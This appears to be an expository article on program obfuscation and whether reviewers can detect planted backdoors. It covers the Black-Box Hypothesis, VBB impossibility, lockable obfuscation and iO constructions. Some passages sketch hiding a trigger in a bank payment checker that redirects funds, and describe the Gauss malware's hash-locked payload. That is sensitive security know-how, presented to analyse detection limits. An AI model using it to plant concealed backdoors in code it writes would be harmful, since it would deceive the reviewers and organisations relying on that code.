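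The 2017 argument is therefore much weaker, but the refutation alone does not make subexponential circuits for Circuit-SAT less remarkable. The standard translation of a circuit into 3-SAT adds a variable for every gate, so a faster method for 3-SAT may not be faster for large circuits with few inputs. The result about counting accepted inputs does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Impagliazzo and colleagues also asked whether the sensitivity conjecture would help them prove the general case. The conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019, implies that any property that is very hard to decide by running the program has a highly sensitive function. But the method requires that function to have a small circuit, and it may not have one.

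### Reviewers too weak to run the program

Chapman and Williams proved versions of the Black-Box Hypothesis for much more limited reviewers. One version covers reviewers in AC0, a class of circuits with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many gates, and any number of wires entering each AND or OR gate. These circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

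The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem. Suppose that an AC0 reviewer could decide some semantic property that a circuit *Q* has and the always-zero circuit with the same number of inputs lacks. To find the parity of a string *y*, the reviewer can build a new circuit that takes an input *x* and outputs 1 exactly when *Q*(*x*) = 1 and *y* has odd parity. This circuit computes the same function as *Q* if *y* has odd parity, and always outputs 0 otherwise, so deciding whether it has the property gives the parity of *y*. Writing down the circuit requires no real computation, because *y* only fills in constants in a fixed template. An AC0 reviewer could then compute parity, which is impossible.

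AC0 reviewers therefore cannot decide any semantic property that holds for some circuits with a given number of inputs and fails for others. They cannot even tell from a circuit's description what it outputs on the all-zeros input, because they are too weak to run an arbitrary circuit. The hypothesis is true for them because they cannot learn such properties by reading the circuit. An engineer with a computer can run the program, so this theorem does not limit what the engineer can learn.

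But the reviewer does not have to be much weaker than the program. Chapman and Williams proved a similar result for programs that are AC0 circuits with *d* layers and reviewers with *d* − 1 layers, even if the reviewers have far more than polynomially many gates.

Chapman and Williams also considered the case where the reviewers are polynomial-size circuits and the programs are nondeterministic circuits, which accept an input if some choice of additional bits makes them output 1. They found that the hypothesis then holds exactly if some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, which is a well-known open question. Running a nondeterministic circuit means solving a satisfiability problem, so here too the reviewer may be unable to run the program. They left open whether the same equivalence holds for ordinary circuits.

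### The hypothesis in late 2026

The original hypothesis, about efficient reviewers and ordinary circuits, is still open. It has no public proof. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described P versus NP as unsettled on November 28. There appears to be no public refutation either.

Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Aaronson wrote that this raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%. Neither VP ≠ VNP nor P ≠ NP would prove the Black-Box Hypothesis, because some property other than satisfiability might still be easy to decide from the code but hard to decide by running it.

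A proof that P = NP would refute the hypothesis, but as Basu and Sabin note, it might not provide an algorithm fast enough to use. If it did, a reviewer with a precise specification could find a trigger in any circuit that had one, and people who plant triggers would lose the one-way functions they use to hide them.

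## Virtual black-box obfuscation: why it fails in general and where it works

A one-way function hides the payment checker's trigger, but a reader can still see the suspicious comparison. Obfuscation would make that unreadable too. Ideally, obfuscated code would reveal nothing beyond what running the program reveals. Cryptographers call this virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation. Barak and colleagues defined it in 2001 and proved in the same paper that no obfuscator achieves it for every program. But VBB obfuscation is possible for some narrow kinds of program, and a vendor can hide a trigger in one of them.

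### The definition

An obfuscator *O* takes a circuit *C* and produces a new circuit *O*(*C*), usually with the help of random choices. It must meet three conditions:

1. *O*(*C*) computes the same function as *C*.
2. *O*(*C*) is at most polynomially larger than *C*.
3. For every efficient reviewer *A*, there are an efficient tester *S* and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit *C*,

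|Pr[*A*(*O*(*C*)) = 1] − Pr[*S*^*C*(1^|*C*|) = 1]| ≤ α(|*C*|).

Here *A* reads the obfuscated code and answers 1 or 0, which might stand for "backdoored" and "clean". The notation *S*^*C* means that *S* can run *C* on inputs of its choice but cannot see its code. The only other information *S* gets is 1^|*C*|, a string of |*C*| 1s, where |*C*| is the size of *C*. So for any reviewer *A* who reads the code and gives a yes-or-no answer, there is a tester *S* who only runs the program and gives the same answer with almost the same probability. The tester's method can depend on *A*, but the same method must work for every *C*.

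The size condition excludes a trivial solution. A complete table of inputs and outputs reveals nothing except the function, but it is exponentially large.

Barak and colleagues limited *A* to a one-bit answer to make the definition as easy to satisfy as possible. If *A* could give longer answers, it could output *O*(*C*) itself, a compact program that computes the same function as *C*. A tester who has seen only some of *C*'s outputs often cannot write such a program, so the stronger definition fails immediately. Ruling out the weaker definition is harder and gives a stronger result.

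A vendor with a VBB obfuscator could write the secret value *s* directly into the payment checker and obfuscate the result, without needing a one-way function. A reviewer with the code would then do hardly better than a tester, whose chance of guessing *s* is negligible. If a VBB obfuscator existed for all circuits, the Black-Box Hypothesis would also be true, because for any reviewer who can decide a semantic property, some tester could do the same.

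### Running one program on another

The impossibility proof relies on the fact that a reviewer can give code to another program as input, as well as read it or run it.

Programs *C* and *D* both contain two random *k*-bit strings, *a* and *b*. *C* returns *b* on input *a*, and *k* zeros on every other input. *D* takes a program *P*, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise. *D* stops if *P* exceeds a polynomial time limit, which is long enough because an obfuscator may slow *C* down only polynomially.

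Suppose a reviewer receives obfuscated copies of both programs and runs the copy of *D* on the copy of *C*. The result is always 1, because obfuscation does not change what either program computes. If the reviewer instead runs the copy of *D* on an obfuscated copy of *Z*, a program that returns *k* zeros on every input, the result is 0 unless *b* is all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The reviewer can therefore tell *C* from *Z* almost perfectly without understanding the code of either.

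A tester with only black-box access is very unlikely to tell *C* from *Z*. Running *C* on a chosen input gives a nonzero result only if that input is *a*. The tester can also write a program *P* and submit it to *D*, but *D* returns 1 only if *P* maps *a* to *b*. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A failed attempt returns zero, which reveals almost nothing about what to try next. After *q* runs, the chance that the tester has seen any difference between *C* and *Z* is at most *q*/2ᵏ.

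VBB obfuscation would require a tester whose answers match the reviewer's in both situations. The reviewer's probability of answering 1 changes by 1 − 2⁻ᵏ when *Z* replaces *C*, and the tester's changes by at most *q*/2ᵏ, so no such tester exists. The tester lacks a working copy of *C* to submit to *D*, and even an unreadable copy would be enough.

The definition concerns a single program, so Barak and colleagues join *C* and *D* into one program *F* with an extra input bit. *F* behaves like *C* when the bit is 0 and like *D* when it is 1. A reviewer with an obfuscated *F* makes two copies, sets the bit to 0 in one and to 1 in the other, and runs the second copy on the first. For a tester, access to *F* is the same as access to *C* and *D* separately. This proves, without any unproved assumption, that no obfuscator works for all ordinary programs.

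### Feeding a circuit to another circuit

The argument does not yet cover circuits, which accept inputs of only one length. To run *D* on *C*, the reviewer has to fit the whole description of *C* into *D*'s input. If the two circuits are separate, *D* can have a long enough input. But if they form a single circuit, fixing the extra bit splits the obfuscated version into two circuits of about the same size. A circuit's description is longer than its input, so the description of the one that computes *C* does not fit into the input of the one that computes *D*.

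Barak and colleagues get around this by letting the reviewer submit *C* one gate at a time. They replace *D* with a circuit that contains a secret encryption key and answers three kinds of query:

1. Given a position *i*, it returns an encryption of the *i*th bit of *a*.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate, and returns an encryption of the result.
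3. Given *k* encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns *a* if they spell *b*. Otherwise it returns zeros.

The reviewer first requests the encrypted bits of *a*. They then go gate by gate through the half that computes *C*, asking *D* to compute each gate on encrypted values. In this homomorphic computation, the reviewer works on encrypted data without being able to read it. The result is an encryption of *b*, the value of *C*(*a*). They submit it to *D*, receive *a*, and confirm that *C* returns something other than zeros on *a*. If the first half computes *Z*, the final check gives only zeros. Each query is short, so the size of the obfuscated circuit no longer matters.

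A tester can make the same queries but doesn't have a circuit that computes *C*. They can apply gates to the encrypted bits of *a*, but the results are encrypted too. *D* reveals *a* only to someone who submits an encryption of *b*, and the tester has no information about *b* unless they have already found *a*. Barak and colleagues prove that the tester's chance of finding *a* is negligible if the encryption scheme meets a standard definition of security. Such schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do.

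For efficient obfuscators, the proof doesn't even need to assume that one-way functions exist. If an efficient VBB obfuscator existed, it could obfuscate a circuit that returns a secret bit on input *a* and 0 on every other input. The function that maps *a*, the bit and the obfuscator's random choices to the obfuscated circuit would then be one-way, because anyone who could invert it could read off the bit, which the obfuscator is supposed to hide. So an efficient obfuscator would imply that one-way functions exist, and the proof shows that if they exist, the obfuscator can't.

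### Programs whose source anyone can recover

Barak and colleagues then add a third part to the joined circuit. On input *a*, this part returns the code of *D* and another random string *w*. A reviewer who holds any circuit that computes the same function can find *a* as before. They then run the part that computes *C* on *a* to get *b*, and the new part on *a* to get *D* and *w*. They can now write out the original circuit exactly. A tester, however, cannot even tell *w* from a new random string.

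The method works on every equivalent circuit, however the obfuscator produced it. Even an obfuscator with unlimited running time cannot hide a single bit of *w*. Recovering the source takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the obfuscated program. A modified construction also defeats obfuscators whose output is occasionally wrong, as long as the chance of error on each input is small. Barak and colleagues left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if its output only had to be right on most inputs.

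Limiting obfuscation to simple programs doesn't help much either. The class TC⁰ contains circuits with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates, where each gate checks whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. If it is hard to factor a standard kind of product of two primes, some TC⁰ circuits are impossible to obfuscate. A class too weak to contain these circuits would also exclude many useful cryptographic functions.

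The result also shows that an early proposal for public-key encryption is unsafe as a general method. In the paper that introduced public-key cryptography, Diffie and Hellman suggested taking a program that encrypts with a secret key, making it incomprehensible, and publishing it. Everyone could then encrypt messages, but only the owner of the key could decrypt them. Barak and colleagues constructed secure private-key schemes for which any program that encrypts also reveals the key. Cryptographers have built public-key encryption in other ways.

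### What the impossibility means for a reviewer

The theorem shows that some programs leak under every obfuscator. It does not imply that a determined reviewer will always find planted behavior, because a vendor who wants to hide a trigger can choose a different program. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived". The reviewer succeeds against it because one part of the program helps them analyze another, and because they know how the designer put the parts together.

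Later work extended the impossibility to more natural programs, but only when the reviewer has extra information. Goldwasser and Kalai (2005), in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that such information is nearly always present in practice. In one example, Alice gives her assistant Bob an obfuscated program that decrypts only her messages about travel. A month later she gives him another, containing the same secret key, for messages about recruiting. Even if each program hides the key on its own, Bob now has both, so a useful definition of obfuscation should guarantee that they are safe together.

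Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, prove that this stronger guarantee is impossible for a broad class of functions, including all pseudorandom functions. These are keyed functions whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The proof assumes that witness encryption exists, which is a way to encrypt a message so that anyone who knows a solution to a given puzzle can read it.

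The puzzle here is to produce a small circuit that agrees with the secret function on a certain list of inputs. A reviewer with the obfuscated program already has such a circuit and can decrypt the message. A tester can learn all the values on the list, but they look random, and random values can't be encoded in a circuit much smaller than the list. As in the original proof, the reviewer gains an advantage by using the code as an input to something else.

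This is a real failure of VBB obfuscation, but it helps little in the search for a backdoor. The reviewer learns one bit that somebody deliberately encrypted so that anyone holding the program could recover it. Unless that person knew about the trigger and put it in the message, the reviewer is no closer to finding it.

### Hiding a password and a message

A point function returns 1 on one secret input and 0 on all others, as a password checker does. Goldwasser and Kalai credit Canetti (1997) with the first way to obfuscate such functions, under a strong version of the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. In *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (2005), Wee gave a construction based on an unusually strong one-way permutation, a one-way function that maps strings to strings of the same length, with no two inputs sharing an output. Both results slightly relax the original definition.

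The one-way function in the payment checker may not provide this much protection, because it prevents a reviewer from recovering all of *s* but may reveal part of it. For example, given a one-way function *f*, we can build a new function that outputs the first half of *s* unchanged, followed by *f* of the second half. It is also one-way, since inverting it requires inverting *f*, yet anyone can read half of *s* from its output. An obfuscated point function must hide every yes-or-no fact about *s* that a tester could not discover.

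It must also do this for every *s*, including values that a random choice would almost never produce. Wee therefore assumes that any polynomial-size circuit can invert the permutation on at most polynomially many inputs. If an attacker can recognize only those few values, a tester can try each of them too, so the attacker gains nothing from the code. The fuller version of *On obfuscating point functions* shows that a similar assumption is necessary for this construction.

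Obfuscation does not protect a secret that is easy to guess. If *s* is a four-digit PIN, anyone who can run the program can find it by trying all 10,000 possibilities. *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output* describes the aim as making exhaustive search essentially the only possible attack. The functions in its title return a whole message on the secret input instead of a 1. Obfuscated, such a function acts as a "digital locker" that releases the message only to someone with the right key. The Firefox password manager has the same purpose, with a master password as the key and the user's saved passwords as the message.

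A digital locker is enough to hide a backdoor. The key serves as the trigger, and the locked message is the payload, the code or instructions that take effect when the trigger arrives. A reviewer who cannot guess the key cannot read the trigger or the payload.

### Locking a whole computation

Point functions belong to a larger class called evasive functions. A family of programs is evasive if, for any input chosen in advance, a random member almost certainly returns 0. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* points out that the tester in the VBB definition can then assume every run would return 0, and so does not need access to the program. Obfuscated code for a random evasive program should therefore reveal almost nothing about which member of the family it is.

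However, some evasive programs cannot be obfuscated. The version of *F* with unlimited input length is evasive, because any input chosen before *a* and *b* are known gives zeros with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. A reviewer can still distinguish *F* from a version with *Z* in place of *C*.

In 2017, two groups independently found a large class of evasive programs that can be obfuscated. Goyal, Koppula and Waters, in *Lockable Obfuscation*, start with any circuit *P*, a message *m* and a lock value *v*. The obfuscated program returns *m* on any input *x* where *P*(*x*) = *v* and rejects all other inputs. Wichs and Zirdelis, in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, define nearly the same thing in different notation.

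The security guarantee requires *v* to be random and secret. No efficient reviewer can then tell the obfuscated program from the output of a simulator given only the sizes of *P* and *m*. The reviewer therefore learns nothing beyond those sizes about what *P* computes, what the message contains or which value opens the lock. Wichs and Zirdelis allow *v* to come from any sufficiently unpredictable source, while Goyal and colleagues choose it uniformly.

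Both constructions rely on the learning with errors (LWE) assumption. In the LWE problem, a solver gets many linear equations modulo some number *q*, all in the same unknown whole numbers, with a small random error added to each result. Without the errors, ordinary algebra would find the unknowns quickly. The assumption is that with the errors, no efficient algorithm can find the unknowns or even distinguish the equations from random ones.

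Goyal and colleagues first handle simple circuits. They turn the circuit into a set of flowcharts, one for each output bit. Each flowchart moves among five states as it reads the input. The obfuscator assigns a random-looking matrix to every state at every step. It then publishes other matrices, with small entries. Multiplying by these takes one state's matrix approximately to the next state's matrix.

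Someone running the program multiplies the matrices that correspond to the bits of *x* and reaches a final matrix for each output bit. The obfuscator has chosen the final matrices so that those spelling *v* sum to nearly zero if the message bit is 0, and to a recognizable size if it is 1. For any other output, the sum is almost certainly too large to count as either. The errors along the way connect the construction to LWE. To complete the security proof, Goyal and colleagues also have to scramble and lengthen both *P*'s output and the lock value before comparing them.

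To handle more complicated circuits, they combine this with homomorphic encryption. The obfuscator encrypts *P* and publishes the ciphertext with a small locked program that contains the decryption key. To run *P* on *x*, a user computes an encryption of *P*(*x*) and gives it to the locked program, which decrypts it and compares the result with *v*. The proof that this hides *P* has two steps. First, since *v* is secret, a simulated program that contains no key can replace the locked one without any reviewer noticing. Second, once the key is gone, an encryption of zeros can replace the encryption of *P*.

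This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, even though both programs in its two-program version have this form. *C* releases the message *b* when its input equals the lock value *a*. *D* runs its input on *a* and compares the result with the lock value *b*. Lockable obfuscation can hide either program alone, but its guarantee does not cover the pair, because *C* contains *D*'s lock value and a reviewer with both programs can give *C* to *D* as input.

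### A locked part in the payment checker

Suppose each file that the bank checks lists 80 payments. The vendor writes a circuit *P* that reads the last digit of every amount, and draws 80 random digits as the lock value, which gives 10⁸⁰ (about 2²⁶⁶) possibilities. The message *m* is an instruction to accept the file and change the account that receives the money. The vendor obfuscates *P* and *m* with this lock value and adds a line to the checker that carries out any instruction the obfuscated program outputs.

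The trigger is now a file with the right final digits, which the vendor can produce by adjusting each amount by a few cents. Overwriting the reference number does not stop it. A reviewer reading the code cannot tell which parts of the file matter, which digits open the lock or what happens when it opens. Nor can they tell whether the message is harmful, because a locked message of the same length containing only zeros would look the same.

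They can still see that the checker contains a large block of matrices and encrypted data, and that the program acts on the block's output. A bank can reject the checker for that reason alone. It could also delete the block, or run it separately on each incoming file and refuse any file that makes it release a message. These defenses work because the locked part is easy to find. They would fail if a vendor could hide the fact that anything was locked.

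### The encrypted payload in Gauss

Gauss, a spying program that mostly targeted users in Lebanon, used a simpler lock of this kind. The security company Kaspersky Lab was studying it in August 2012. According to SecurityWeek's *Hashcat Project Releases Tool Help Crack Mysterious Gauss Payload*, Gauss collected passwords and information about customers of several Lebanese banks. Its Godel module spread through infected USB sticks and carried an encrypted payload that Kaspersky could not open.

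Kaspersky's researchers could read the code that decrypts the payload, and Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* describes how it works:

1. The module lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs. It adds any item in the Program Files folder whose name starts with a character that comes after "z" in the Unicode character table, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~".
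2. It forms every possible pair from this list. To each pair it appends a fixed 16-byte value and applies the hash function MD5, and then applies MD5 to the result 10,000 more times.
3. If no result matches a value stored in the module, it stops.
4. If one matches, it hashes that pair again with a different fixed value to make a decryption key, decrypts the payload and runs it.

The comparison in step 3 has the same form as the one-way version of the payment checker, with a pair of names as the trigger. The module does not store the decryption key, so an analyst cannot read the payload from the code alone. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success. It then published the stored hashes and up to 32 bytes from the start of each encrypted section, and asked cryptographers for help. The password-cracking project hashcat released a tool for the search. No one appears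 to have publicly reported decrypting the payload since.

Investigators could not decrypt Gauss's payload, but they could still classify Gauss as malware from its other modules and the presence of Godel. They lacked both the trigger and the payload, and finding one might not have revealed the other. Kaspersky's Schouwenberg explained in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that even someone who cracked the key and read the payload might never learn which computers it was meant for. That might require finding a machine on which the payload had run.

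Gauss has none of the guarantees of lockable obfuscation. The strength of its lock depends on how hard two names are to guess. If the unusual name has ten letters from the 28-letter Arabic alphabet, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. Trying them all with a single known folder name would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ MD5 computations, a large search but tiny compared with 2²⁵⁶. The designers probably had little choice, since the payload had to recognize a computer that somebody else had set up. Because the payment vendor will be the one sending the triggering file, it can use a random lock value that nobody could guess.

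## Indistinguishability obfuscation: what it guarantees and whether it can be built

Lockable obfuscation works for only one kind of program. An obfuscator for every circuit has to guarantee less than VBB obfuscation does. Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker guarantee, which they called indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), in the same paper that proved VBB obfuscation impossible. If two programs compute the same function, the obfuscated code should not reveal which of them it came from. Cryptographers took almost twenty years to base a construction of iO on well-studied assumptions, and it is still far too slow to use.

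### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient procedure, usually one that makes random choices, that turns a circuit *C* into a new circuit iO(*C*). As with VBB obfuscation, the new circuit must compute the same function and be at most polynomially larger. The security condition is different. For every efficient reviewer *A* there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits *C*₀ and *C*₁ that have the same size and compute the same function,

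|Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₀)) = 1] − Pr[*A*(iO(*C*₁)) = 1]| ≤ α(|*C*₀|).

Even a reviewer who knows both original circuits cannot tell which one the obfuscator received. The two circuits must be the same size because obfuscated code may reveal roughly how large the original was. A programmer can pad the smaller circuit with gates that do nothing.

Suppose a shop uses a program to calculate prices from wholesale costs. One version adds 20% and then takes off a 10% discount. Another adds 50% and then takes off 28%. Both multiply the cost by 1.08, so they compute the same function. If the shop pads and obfuscates its program, a customer who has the code cannot tell which markup the shop uses. No obfuscator can stop the customer from finding the factor 1.08 by running the program once.

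The definition does not directly guarantee anything about two programs that differ on even one input, such as a payment checker with a trigger and the same checker without it.

### Easy to achieve without a time limit

Barak and colleagues showed that iO is simple to build if the obfuscator has unlimited running time. Given a circuit *C*, the obfuscator goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order of their descriptions and outputs the first one that computes the same function. It therefore outputs the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so even a reviewer with unlimited computing power cannot tell which of the two was obfuscated.

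This obfuscator is too slow to use, because the list is exponentially long and checking whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. But it shows that no proof like the one against VBB obfuscation can rule out iO. It also means that iO alone does not imply that any problem is hard. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) point out that if BPP contained NP, an obfuscator could efficiently find a standard form of every circuit, so iO would exist even though one-way functions would not.

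### Why iO is the best possible obfuscation

The guarantee hides which of two programs was obfuscated, and its usefulness is not obvious. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) gave it a more intuitive meaning in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*. They call an obfuscator best possible if anything an efficient reviewer can learn from the obfuscated program can also be learned efficiently from every other program of the same size that computes the same function.

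Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that an efficient obfuscator is best possible exactly when it achieves iO. To see why iO implies best possible, suppose a reviewer extracts some information from iO(*C*₁), and let *C*₂ be an equivalent circuit of the same size. Anyone who has *C*₂ can obfuscate it and apply the reviewer's method to iO(*C*₂). If the results were noticeably different, the method could be used to tell the two obfuscated circuits apart, which iO forbids. So whatever leaks from iO(*C*₁) also leaks from *C*₂.

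For the other direction, suppose a reviewer outputs the whole obfuscated program. If the obfuscator is best possible, someone holding only *C*₂ can efficiently produce something that looks like the obfuscation of *C*₁. That output must also look like the obfuscation of *C*₂, since *C*₂ is equivalent to itself. The two obfuscations therefore look alike.

The first argument fails for the alphabetical obfuscator because it would take too long for the person holding *C*₂ to run. That obfuscator might output a circuit so simple that it reveals facts no efficient reviewer could have worked out from *C*₂.

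Even the best possible obfuscation of a program may still hide little. For the programs that Barak and colleagues used against VBB obfuscation, every equivalent program reveals the secret string *w*. An indistinguishability obfuscator is allowed to reveal *w* too, so their theorem does not rule out iO.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also give an example of iO that is efficient and needs no unproved assumptions. It applies to ordered decision diagrams, which are read-once flowcharts that examine the input bits in a fixed order. Every function has a unique smallest flowchart, and the obfuscator can quickly reduce a larger one to it. For the payment checker's comparison, which accepts only if the reference number equals *s*, the smallest flowchart has a single path to "accept", and that path spells out *s*. The obfuscation therefore reveals *s* completely, although it hides how the vendor wrote the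 comparison.

Circuits allow many more ways of writing the same function, and some of those ways hide *s*. An obfuscated circuit must hide *s* about as well as any equivalent circuit of the same size.

Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that if an efficient obfuscator achieved iO against reviewers with unlimited computing power, even for a very simple class of circuits, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes built on NP, and most theorists believe that it has infinitely many distinct levels. If they are right, any efficient iO for all circuits must rely on problems that reviewers lack the time to solve.

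### The first candidates and the attacks on them

One-way functions do not seem to be enough to build iO. Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh (2026), in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, cite a proof that, under plausible assumptions, iO cannot be built by using one-way functions purely as a black box.

Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first candidate indistinguishability obfuscator for general circuits in 2013. Its core represents a circuit as a long sequence of steps, each of which reads one input bit and has two matrices, one for each value of the bit. To run the program, a user multiplies the matrices that match the input and checks whether a certain entry of the product is zero. The obfuscator encodes the numbers in the matrices with a multilinear map, which is meant to let users add hidden numbers, multiply them many times and test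 whether the final result is zero, but learn nothing else.

No known multilinear map had a security proof based on an established assumption, and attackers soon found weaknesses. Besides its result, a successful zero test revealed a small number that depended on the hidden values. An attacker could collect many of these numbers and use them to set up and solve equations. Designers changed their schemes, and others attacked the new versions. Jain and colleagues call the effort to understand the assumptions behind these schemes "tortuous".

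A more lasting line of work reduced how many times users had to multiply hidden numbers. A bilinear map, which cryptographers had used and studied for years, allows one multiplication. By 2020, researchers knew how to build iO from a bilinear map, two other established assumptions and a special kind of pseudorandom generator. Only the generator was missing, and Jain and colleagues found a way to build it.

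### Four well-studied assumptions

The construction by Jain and colleagues is secure if all four of these assumptions hold:

1. **Learning with errors (LWE).** This is the assumption behind lockable obfuscation, that linear equations with small errors look random. Here the equations are modulo a prime *p*.
2. **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** This also concerns linear equations modulo *p*, but most of them are exactly right and a few are off by a completely random amount. With ℓ unknowns, the fraction with errors is 1/ℓ^δ for some δ between 0 and 1. It is hard to distinguish these equations from equations with random results.
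3. **Local pseudorandom generators.** Some pseudorandom generator stretches *n* bits to *n*^(1+τ) bits for some τ > 0, with each output bit depending on only a constant number of seed bits.
4. **Symmetric external Diffie–Hellman (SXDH).** A bilinear map combines elements of two mathematical groups. In each group, given a fixed element *g* and the values *g*^x and *g*^y for random *x* and *y*, it is hard to distinguish *g*^(xy) from a random element.

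"Hard" has a stronger meaning here than in most of cryptography. Each problem must resist attackers whose running time is 2^(*k*^β), where *k* is the size of the secret and β is a positive constant, possibly very small. If the problems are assumed to resist just polynomial-time attackers, the assumptions give only functional encryption, a tool used to build iO.

Cryptographers introduced versions of all four assumptions between 1994 and 2009 for purposes unrelated to obfuscation, such as public-key encryption, so people had been trying to break them for years before anyone used them for iO. This is the main reason to trust this construction more than its predecessors, although it doesn't prove that any of the four problems is hard.

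The missing generator had to produce its output with only one multiplication of secret values. An ordinary local generator may need more, since an output bit that depends on five seed bits can involve the product of all five. Jain and colleagues solved this with LPN. They publish the seed masked by the results of LPN equations, which are added to it. Anyone can then compute the generator on the masked seed. The masked output is correct except at the few places affected by an error in the equations, so a short secret list can record the corrections. Unmasking the output and applying the corrections take only one multiplication of secret values, which a bilinear map can do.

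Later work needed only three assumptions and did not need LWE. *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* (Hsieh, Jain and Lin, 2025) lists the three as LPN over large fields, a close relative of SXDH, and either local pseudorandom generators or a sparse version of LPN.

### From functional encryption to iO

In functional encryption, a key for a function *F* lets its holder compute *F*(*m*) from an encryption of *m* without learning anything else about *m*. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, a survey by the co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits two groups with finding roughly the same way to turn this into iO in 2015. In outline, it works as follows for a program *P* with *n* input bits:

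1. The obfuscator publishes an encryption of *P* together with an empty string.
2. It also publishes a key for each input bit. From an encryption of *P* and the first few bits of an input, the next key produces two new encryptions. One contains *P* and the same bits followed by 0, and the other contains *P* and the same bits followed by 1.
3. The user keeps the encryption that matches the next bit of their input, and repeats this until they have an encryption of *P* and a complete input *x*.
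4. A final key turns this into *P*(*x*).

The user follows a single path through a tree with 2ⁿ endpoints, and nobody has to write out the rest. The function for each key includes the encryption procedure for the next level. If encrypting a message took as long as computing the function on it, the running time would multiply at every level, so the method needs functional encryption in which encrypting is much faster than computing the function.

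To prove security, cryptographers replace one program with an equivalent one, input by input. There are 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs, and a tiny advantage for the attacker at each step could add up, so the construction needs the stronger form of hardness.

Another route starts from the complete table of a program's inputs and outputs, which would be perfect iO if it were not exponentially long. An obfuscator known as xiO works on programs with small tables. It can take as long as writing out the table, but it must produce code that is substantially shorter than the table. Hsieh and colleagues note that xiO is enough to build iO for all circuits if LWE is hard. Many of the newer constructions aim for xiO.

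### Quantum computers and the search for a replacement

SXDH would fail against a large enough quantum computer, which could use Shor's algorithm to recover *x* from *g*^x and then check whether the last element is *g*^(xy). The three-assumption version also uses a bilinear map, so it has the same weakness.

Cryptographers would like to build iO from LWE alone, which has no known efficient quantum attack, but nobody knows how. In August 2026, Barhoush and colleagues wrote that nobody had built quantum-resistant iO from standard assumptions or shown that standard proof methods cannot do it.

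The lattice-based candidates need an assumption beyond LWE. They encrypt the program so that a user can compute an encrypted table of its outputs, and the obfuscator publishes a hint that lets the user read those outputs. The hint depends on the secrets or errors that protect the program, so security rests on the new assumption that the noisy equations still look the same to someone who has the hint.

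Hsieh and colleagues list an attack on one of these assumptions, subspace flooding, and counterexamples to two others. They add their own counterexamples to versions of a fourth, private-coin evasive LWE, which researchers had used to obfuscate programs with random-looking outputs. An attack breaks an assumption as stated, while a counterexample shows that it fails for some specific way of filling in its details, so a more careful version might still hold.

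Hsieh and colleagues observed that the successful attackers had mostly ignored the noisy equations and studied the hints or the errors they revealed. Their own assumption, circular security with random opening (CRO), is meant to remove both weaknesses. Its hint is the randomness behind a particular encryption of zero. The hint looks random on its own, and combining it with the public key in the obvious way gives exactly that encryption of zero, which an attacker could have computed anyway. With some earlier hints, the corresponding equation held only approximately, and the difference revealed information about the errors.

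That is a good argument that known kinds of attack will fail, but a weaker one for new kinds. The designers of the earlier assumptions also believed their hints were safe. CRO was introduced only in 2025, while researchers have been trying to break LWE since 2005.

### What it costs to run

The early candidates were slow even on tiny programs. Banescu, Ochoa and colleagues (2015), in *Idea*, implemented the 2013 candidate and concluded from their benchmarks that it was far from practical. In 2017, Shai Halevi and colleagues obfuscated programs with 80 input bits and just over 100 internal states, among the largest on record. They did this by leaving out a protection against users who give inconsistent values for the same input bit, so their obfuscator supports only programs that read each bit once. They did not expect existing schemes to handle much larger programs.

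The constructions with the best security arguments are much slower. In June 2026, Vitalik put their running time somewhere above λ¹⁰, where λ is set so that breaking the scheme should take about 2^λ steps. For a typical λ of 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰. A month later, in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik (2026) wrote that a realistic estimate of the running time for one of these constructions would exceed the lifetime of the universe. Much of the running time comes from nesting several kinds of encryption and repeating the work for every input bit.

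*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes one of these bottlenecks. The user multiplies matrices to prepare an encoding of the whole input, rather than encrypting again at each input bit. The user then runs the program on encrypted data, and a final step reveals the result only if the user ran the right computation. In a June 2026 revision, Suegami and colleagues estimate that their method makes the step from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster.

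The whole program speeds up by less than that factor because decrypting the functional encryption now takes nearly all of the estimated running time. The improved step takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent. Vitalik calls the total "planetary" rather than "galactic", meaning that it is still infeasible but a few more optimizations might make some uses possible.

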